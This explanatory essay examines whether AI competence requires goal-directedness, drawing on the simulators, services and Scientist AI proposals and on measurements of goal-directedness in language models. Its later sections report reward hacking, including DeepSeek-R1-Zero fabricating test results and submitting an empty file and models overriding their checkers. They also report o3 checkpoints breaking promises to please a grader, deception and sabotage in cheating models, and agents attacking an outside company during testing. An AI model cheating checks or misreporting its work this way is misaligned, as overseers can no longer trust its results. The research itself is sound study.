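|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Only if part of the engine learned from data | Only if the model learned from data |
| Search | Yes, through a huge number of positions | No |
| Task pursuit | Yes, it plays to win whatever the opponent does | No |
| Lasting aims | No | No |

A weather model calculates tomorrow's weather from today's. Better measurements and faster computers have made such models much more accurate, but no part of them compares forecasts by their effects. Whether a forecast of rain would keep people at home makes no difference to the calculation. A chess engine does compare moves by their effects, and it changes its plan when the opponent does something unexpected. But after the match, it does nothing to find weaker opponents or to stop anyone from switching it off.

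A program can also search for the best action without pursuing a task. Google Maps compares routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it. The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, whom the essayist Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, calls such a program a tool. An agent may do the same calculation to find the best action, but it then carries that action out.

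Researchers call a system goal-directed if it chooses outputs because of the outcomes it expects from them, and adjusts its outputs when circumstances change so that it still reaches those outcomes. Task pursuit and lasting aims both fit this description. Learning needs some measure of error, and hard problems probably need some search, so the dispute is mostly about whether competence also requires task pursuit or lasting aims.

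### Predictors that can play any part

Early writers on AI safety debated three designs. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes them as agents, which pursue an aim without further instructions; genies, which carry out an order and then wait for the next; and oracles, which only answer questions. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus argues that a model trained to predict text is none of these and is more like the laws of physics, which govern a person taking an exam but do not pass or fail it. janus calls the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. The same model can continue a story from the point of view of a smuggler or of the customs officer who catches him.

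janus proposes a general claim, the prediction orthogonality thesis. A model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any aims and any level of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. Getting better at prediction does not favour one character's aims over another's, and it doesn't make the model worse at predicting foolish people or the weather.

Pretraining compares each prediction with text that already exists, so a model gains nothing by trying to steer the text. Suppose that 60% of diary entries with a certain beginning go on to describe sunshine and 40% describe fog, and that descriptions of fog are easier to predict. A model that gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67 on this prediction. If it gave fog a probability of 0.99 to steer the text towards the easier topic, its loss would rise to 2.77. The text that follows would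 be no easier to predict, because it comes from the same diaries whatever the model predicts.

Pretraining therefore doesn't reward a model for pursuing aims of its own, though a model might still acquire them. janus's conclusion holds only if the model learns only to predict, and *Simulators* leaves open how to test that. The argument also covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning can reward outputs for their results, and janus expects it to produce agents by default.

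The simulated characters also complicate the argument. To continue a scientist's notebook well, a model has to work out what the scientist is trying to do. If someone connects the model's outputs to a laboratory, the simulated scientist could pursue a task there. janus accepts this, but points out that such characters are temporary and can vanish when the scene changes. So the argument better supports the claim that a system can be competent without lasting aims than the claim that it can be competent without pursuing tasks.

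In Decision Transformer, the user supplies the goal. The model is trained on records of actions and the rewards that followed, and it learns to predict the actions. The user then enters a high reward, and the model predicts the actions that would go with it. According to janus, this works very well even when the records contain only random behaviour, so imitation doesn't limit a model to the skill of its examples.

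A user who wants a new discovery has to do more than specify the desired result. janus doubts that a model of limited power can go straight to writing the article that announces a solution, because articles rarely present ideas in an order in which anyone could find them. It would be better to have the model continue an investigation step by step, which is related to conditioning a predictor on the records of a research project. If the model gives an answer too early, its remaining steps may only rationalise that answer.

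### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that very capable AI could consist of many services instead of one agent. Each service performs a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. The system would be general because it could develop new services when people need them, and developing a service is itself a limited task. AI research could work this way too, with one service proposing designs, another training them and a third testing the results.

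Drexler's services can pursue tasks, so he is arguing only that competence doesn't require lasting aims. His argument depends on being able to divide large problems into limited ones. That is easy when people understand a problem, because they know what each part has to produce. For an open problem, finding the right division may take most of the effort. For example, someone looking for points one unit apart would have had to suspect that a sequence of number fields would help before asking a specialist service for one. A service could propose ways of dividing the problem, but its proposals might have to change after every failed attempt, and a long project would then need something to keep track of them.

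### A scientist that only answers questions

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a system without task pursuit, called Scientist AI. It has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the observations and estimates how probable each one is. An inference machine uses these theories to answer questions. If $D$ is the data, $x$ the question and $T$ a theory, the probability of the answer $y$ is

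$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(y \mid x, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

The system averages the predictions of its theories, weighting each by the theory's probability. Suppose the world model has two theories about fish oil and Raynaud's disease. The first, which has a probability of 0.7, is that thick blood causes the symptoms, which would give a trial of fish oil an 80% chance of success. The second, which has a probability of 0.3, is that thick blood is only a side effect, which would give the trial a 10% chance. The predicted chance of success is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59%. If the trial succeeds, the probability of the first theory rises to 0.56 / 0.59 ≈ 95%.

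An ordinary language model mixes what it has learned about the world with habits about what to say, and training on people's approval can change both at once. Bengio and colleagues want to separate the two, so that the right answer depends on the theories and the data, not on the answer's effects. They also want the world model to explain why people write what they do, rather than imitate them. An astronomer's statement about Venus would then be evidence of what astronomers believe, and evidence about Venus only to the extent that astronomers are reliable.

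The 2025 paper is a proposal, and its hardest step is the sum over theories. There are far too many theories to list, so the system has to search for good ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to produce theories roughly in proportion to their probability. This search involves no task pursuit, because it scores a theory by how well it explains the data rather than by what happens after somebody hears the answer. The search may still miss the true theory. There may also be too little data to decide between theories, and then someone needs to run an experiment.

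### Does a hard problem require a search for plans?

In a written exchange from September 2021, the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI could understand the world much better than people while being much less "agentic". Ngo thought this plausible. He argued that evolution made people pursue goals because they had to survive, and that each generation had to relearn what its parents knew. An AI trained only to prove theorems would face neither pressure, and might become far better than people at mathematics without any goals about the outside world.

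One of Yudkowsky's replies was an argument about search, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Solving a hard new problem means finding a series of steps that leads to a certain result.
2. To find it, a system must in effect search through possible steps and select them by where they lead.
3. Training will probably produce general patterns for doing this, because the same patterns can solve many smaller problems.
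4. Those patterns would also work on the outside world, so a system that is good enough at hard problems could pursue outcomes there too.

Yudkowsky compares this to training a program to drive red cars. The program can probably drive blue cars too, even if it has never seen one. The search does not have to be visible as a separate step. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, small changes may occur throughout its brain. The next time, it may only look up stored patterns, but these lead it towards the mouse because they were shaped by earlier successes and failures.

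Mathematics is a good test of the argument, since mathematicians constantly set themselves smaller goals. Suppose a program is trying to prove a theorem and can work on one of three lemmas (smaller results that might help). For each lemma, it estimates the chance of proving it and the chance that the lemma would then lead to a proof of the theorem.

| Lemma | Chance of proving it | Chance that it leads to the theorem | Product |
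|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The program tries lemma B. This is search, and if the program revises its estimates after each failure and carries on, it is also pursuing a task. But choosing B doesn't require a lasting aim, since a few lines of ordinary code could choose the largest product. The table has no row for getting more computers or persuading someone to accept a weaker theorem, and the program stops when it has a proof.

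Yudkowsky partly agrees. He says that human mathematics is "very much about goals", but that an outer program like the one in AlphaZero could direct the search. He therefore thinks it would "plausibly be much easier" to build a non-agentic superhuman theorem prover. He considers science harder because it involves hypotheses about the real world, and designing an experiment requires planning. Analysing data the AI did not help collect falls somewhere between mathematics and active science.

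Ngo then proposed a planner for hypothetical situations. A user describes a situation and a goal, and the planner writes a plan but doesn't carry it out. Yudkowsky accepted that such a system makes sense and might be somewhat safer, but said that someone could make it dangerous by describing the real world as the hypothetical situation. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* similarly argues that an oracle's search for powerful plans is dangerous even if the oracle only outputs them. According to *Tools want to become agents*, the best plan may be to use the AI itself as an agent, because it is one of the most effective resources its user has.

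These are serious objections to the planner's safety, but they don't show that it would be less competent without aims of its own. In fact, they depend on its plans working.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from being skilled at one kind of problem to pursuing outcomes elsewhere. Yudkowsky's evidence is that people evolved by making stone tools and outwitting each other, and later built nuclear power plants with the same brains. Ngo replied that people have this breadth because they had to learn so much afresh in every generation. He expected, for example, that an AI would lack long-term memory if its training never rewarded having one. Yudkowsky answered that, as he recalled, a model called Transformer-XL was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens and then handled stretches of about 4,000.

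Experiments on transfer in small models partly support each side. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the ability to combine skills transferred to a new kind of puzzle, but basic skills did not. In any case, a system may be able to pursue an outcome without having it as a lasting aim.

### Do agents learn more than tools?

Gwern's essay makes an economic argument and an argument about learning. The economic argument is that people want results, so a driver wants to reach a destination and directions are only a substitute. People also slow machines down. If a person's checks take half the time of a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program would only double the overall speed. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, people first chose most of the moves and later chose between the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, people increasingly contributed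 mistakes. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it.

A speed advantage may well explain why companies build agents, but it doesn't show that other systems reach a limit on what they can solve. If an agent solves a problem in a day and a tool with a human operator takes ten, customers will probably choose the agent, yet both have solved the problem. A large enough difference in speed can become a practical limit. If a proof takes a million attempts and a person has to approve each one, the approvals take almost two years of nonstop work at a minute each, or less than 12 days at a second each. That delay is a reason to remove the person from the loop, but doing so doesn't require giving the system goals, because a program can approve the attempts by a fixed rule.

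Gwern's argument about learning is more relevant to competence. Because some examples and calculations are much more useful than others, he argues, a system that chooses what to learn from and what to compute will learn more than one that takes whatever it gets. He concludes that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as more useful. He also offers a short proof that an agent can do anything a tool can, and sometimes more, because it can always choose not to act. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

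A learner that chooses its examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose a chemist has 1,024 doses of a drug and wants to find the lowest one that works. Testing them in random order takes about 680 tests on average, while repeatedly testing the middle of the range that must contain the answer takes 10.

However, "test the middle dose" is a fixed rule that fits in one line of code. Gwern counts many such choices as agency, including which parts of a sentence a network attends to, how long it computes and which examples it trains on. Every transformer uses attention, so by this standard even janus's simulator is partly an agent. Agents in this broad sense do learn more, but they need not have lasting aims, and often they need not pursue tasks in the outside world either.

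Gwern's case is stronger when no existing data contain a success. Suppose a robot arm must make ten correct movements in a row to grip an object, choosing from ten options each time. Random movements would succeed about once in ten billion attempts, so a collection of random attempts would almost certainly contain nothing to imitate. A system that repeats and varies its most promising attempts can succeed much sooner. AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only when it played against itself, in positions missing from the human games. Both systems must pursue a task during training, but neither needs an aim beyond gripping the object or winning the game.

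### Does new knowledge require experience?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that learning from human data is approaching its limit. AI developers have used up most of the high-quality text, or soon will, and that text can't contain new theorems and technologies that lie beyond what people understand. A system must therefore produce its own data by acting in an environment, with rewards based on the results of its actions rather than on people's judgements of them in advance. They note that a model trained to imitate human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain the physical world in terms of spirits, and that only contact with the world can correct such mistakes.

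Their best example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and produced about 100 million more by reinforcement learning with a proof checker.

Planetary records, protein sequences and separate research papers can all contain more than anyone has noticed, and a system without rewards can find some of it. The weakest premise is therefore that the human record contains only what people understand. But that premise holds for facts that have left no trace in any record. Reasoning about old text cannot determine the result of an experiment when the text is compatible with several results.

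In that case the system needs new observations, but it doesn't have to make them itself. A weather model learns from each day's weather without causing any of it. Scientist AI could update its theories after a trial run by doctors, and could help them choose the trial. In the fish oil example, the trial has an 80% chance of success under one theory and 10% under the other, so the result would help a lot in deciding between them. An experiment with a 50% chance of success under both theories would not help. The doctors could run the experiment for which the theories' predictions differ most.

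Rewards become important when a system has to find a long series of actions that nobody can demonstrate. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from months or years of continuous experience and to pursue long-term goals. AlphaProof doesn't show that such long-term experience or goals are necessary, because each theorem was a separate task and the reward for proving it didn't depend on what happened later.

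### Who can supply the choices?

People already make many of the choices that an agent would otherwise make. OpenAI's researchers gave their model a list of Erdős problems, and Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. Fixed procedures determine other choices. For example, R-Zero's reward for setting problems follows a rule that its developers wrote in advance.

A rule works well when its author knows what makes a choice good. Testing the middle dose is efficient because every dose above the threshold works and every dose below it fails. Nobody knows a similar rule for deciding which two fields of research to combine. People can use their judgment, but they are slow and may reject a good idea because it looks unpromising, as may have happened with the unit distance problem.

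A model can learn to make such choices from past results without pursuing a task. Wen and colleagues' system learned to predict which of two research ideas would work better, but it didn't carry out either. A short program could use such a predictor to rank a hundred ideas, then run the top-ranked one, add the result to the predictor's input and repeat until an experiment succeeds. The whole system would pursue a task, although the predictor alone would not. The system would have a lasting aim only if the program carried an outcome over from one task to the next, or if training had given the predictor an aim that nobody intended.

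## What do trained models show about competence and goal-directedness?

Researchers have to look at what a model does to tell whether training has given it a goal, because the model's design doesn't show this. They also have to distinguish having a goal from being good at reaching it, since a weak chess player may want to win as much as a champion does.

### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

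The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, and it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Someone who knows nothing about the mouse would give each direction a probability of 0.5. Someone who assumes that it wants the cheese but makes mistakes can give the right direction a probability of 0.8. The score is the improvement in the average logarithm of the probability:

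$$(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2) - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that moved at random would score 0, and one that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two directions. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour depends just as reliably on where the cheese is.

The researchers tested the measure on simple programs that cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. Making more of the programs' moves random lowered the score. Enlarging the target area also lowered it, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

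This measure is hard to apply to language models. Any fixed habit counts as fully goal-directed if the habit itself is taken as the goal, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. A model could also get a misleadingly low score if nobody tests for its real goal. The score also depends on skill, so a mouse that wants the cheese but often gets lost will score badly.

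### Does a model use the abilities it has?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove skill from the measure. They ask how much of its ability a model applies to a task that someone has set:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of ability} - \text{random result}}$$

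In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but a single reading of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm. Averaging four readings halves the error.

Suppose the blocks are 10, 8 and 6 cm tall. The possible two-block towers are 18, 16 and 14 cm, so choosing at random gives 16 cm on average. To estimate what a model could achieve, the researchers first ask it only to measure a block, then simulate how well it would choose with errors of that size. If the simulated towers average 17.6 cm but the model's real towers average 16.8 cm, the model gains 0.8 cm over random choice out of a possible 1.6 cm, so it scores 0.5. A second model that measures badly might manage only 16.6 cm at best. If it achieves that, it scores 1, although its towers are shorter than the first model's.

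The researchers tested eight chat models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on this and three other block tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once.

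Models' goal-directedness scores had little to do with their ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could follow a given building plan almost perfectly, but when they had to make the plan themselves, they did no better than the other models. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect a stable property of each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap between its ability and its performance.

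These results show that competence doesn't guarantee goal-directedness, because a model can have a skill and not apply it. They don't show how competent a system with no goals could be. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model could score low because it was trained to keep its answers short.

Models can also drift from a goal they were given. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that irrelevant cues that looked like goals could influence an agent. The paper also looked for information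 about the goal inside the network, partly because an agent may pursue a goal and still fail for lack of ability.

### Cheating the check

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing a check, so the model may learn to pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step computer tasks that they could complete honestly or by exploiting a flaw. In one task, the model had to train and test a small prediction program. DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented plausible test results and handed in an empty file, which satisfied the automatic check.

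R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, cheated in 13.9% of runs, more than any other model tested. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same pretraining but whose later training relied mainly on example answers, cheated in 0.6%. Thaman notes that the two models differ in all their training after pretraining, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero also wasn't trained on any examples that might have taught it to behave honestly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks.

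Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that later training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. If so, models could be especially likely to cheat on unsolved problems, because they may be unable to solve them honestly.

Supervised fine-tuning can teach cheating too. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured three Qwen models on a separate programming test before training, after fine-tuning on artificial examples, and after reinforcement learning on a number puzzle with a flawed check. Cheating increased during training in all three, and in one it rose from 3% to 38%. The models had learned to override the program that checked their puzzle answers, but on the programming test they wrote code that returned the expected answers to the visible tests, so they had learned more than one specific trick.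 The model that started at 3% had already had instruction training, so that rate does not describe a base model.

### Does the model care what the grader wants?

Cheating could be a habit that training happened to reward, or the model could be working out what the grader (the process that scores its answers) will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for the second possibility. Trying to please the grader and trying to do what the developers intend lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

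Researchers took two checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from different stages of OpenAI's reinforcement learning of o3 and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, while the other's claimed the reverse. The researchers then gave the copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

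| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 programming tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than others. When the documents instead described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, their effect changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become easier to influence. In another experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

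The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so the rates may differ in released models. Models can also recognise this kind of test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between user and grader as a test and sided with the user.

This is good evidence of goal-directedness, in the sense of choosing outputs for their expected results, because the later checkpoint changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the reward changed. It is weaker evidence of lasting aims. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may think about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. Their test also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another aim. Thaman cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning also showed deception and sabotage-like behaviour in some other tests, so the effects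 can extend beyond a single task.

Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI agents attacked an outside company while being tested in July 2026. METR, a research organisation that investigated, judged that the agents apparently cared more about fooling the scorer than about solving their tasks honestly.

Models seem able to become competent without reward hacking. Thaman made the tasks harder to exploit, which cut cheating by 88% without lowering the models' success rate. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning to write programs cheated in 49.8% of its answers under one of the prompts. Penalising the model for departing from its original behaviour reduced the cheating but also prevented most of the improvement in accuracy. Another training method suppressed the cheating and kept the improvement.

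### Competence with little agency

Some very competent systems show no sign of pursuing anything. Protein models learn only to predict sequences, yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a small one, with 111 million weights, that outperformed the previous leading method. Base language models did better than chat versions on BrainBench, the test of neuroscience results.

The unit-distance proof shows that a model can solve an open problem with little action in the outside world and no evidence of a lasting aim. The model produced the mathematics from a single prompt, and did not have to run experiments, use other people's computers or keep a project going for months. But the proof doesn't show that a pure predictor could have done the same. A single prompt can set off a very long chain of thought, in which a model tries an approach and, when it fails, tries another. That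 is task pursuit, even if it all happens in text. The model may also have learned to persist through reinforcement learning.

### Why the comparison is difficult

The strongest language models have usually had every kind of training, so if one solves a hard problem and also cheats on a test, it is unclear which stage of training caused either. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) therefore used models from late 2024, before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became standard. This makes it easier to see what new training adds, but these models are much weaker than today's.

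Differences in skill also make cheating rates hard to interpret. A model has to understand a check to find its flaws, so a more capable model may cheat more often without being more inclined to cheat. It may also cheat less often because it can solve the task honestly. Base models are hard to include because they may fail a block task just by not following instructions. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these models often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

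A cleaner experiment would train copies of one base model, some on examples and others with rewards, until all were equally good at a task. Researchers could then compare how often the copies cheated and how well they did on harder problems. None of the studies here does this. Countdown-Code follows the same models through successive stages of training, but they became both better at the task and more likely to cheat.

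### Building a system without goals

The most ambitious attempt to build a competent system without goals is Scientist AI, the design that separates a model of the world from the part that answers questions. Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he said the group would first demonstrate the method on open-source models, then seek the resources to train at the scale of the leading systems. He wants Scientist AI to monitor agents, and says it must be at least as smart as they are to do so.

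By late 2026, the main published progress was theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and nothing in the training encourages that. Separate code that people can inspect would carry out actions such as searches. The argument is about safety and doesn't establish how well the predictor would answer hard questions.

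LawZero has also been gathering funding and computing power to build the system. In July, it received computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate the main components at scale (LawZero, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, which will pay for more researchers and computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. On 10 November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that researchers were still building the system. LawZero had apparently not published any comparison of the system with an agent of similar size.

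The nearest available comparison is much narrower. Wen and colleagues' system for predicting which of two research ideas would work better was far more accurate than the ordinary GPT-4.1, so a specialised predictor can outperform a general chat model. But neither was acting as an agent, and an agent with enough time and computing power could have tested both ideas to find out. A fair test of Scientist AI would have to give it experimental results too, perhaps by letting it choose experiments for people to run.
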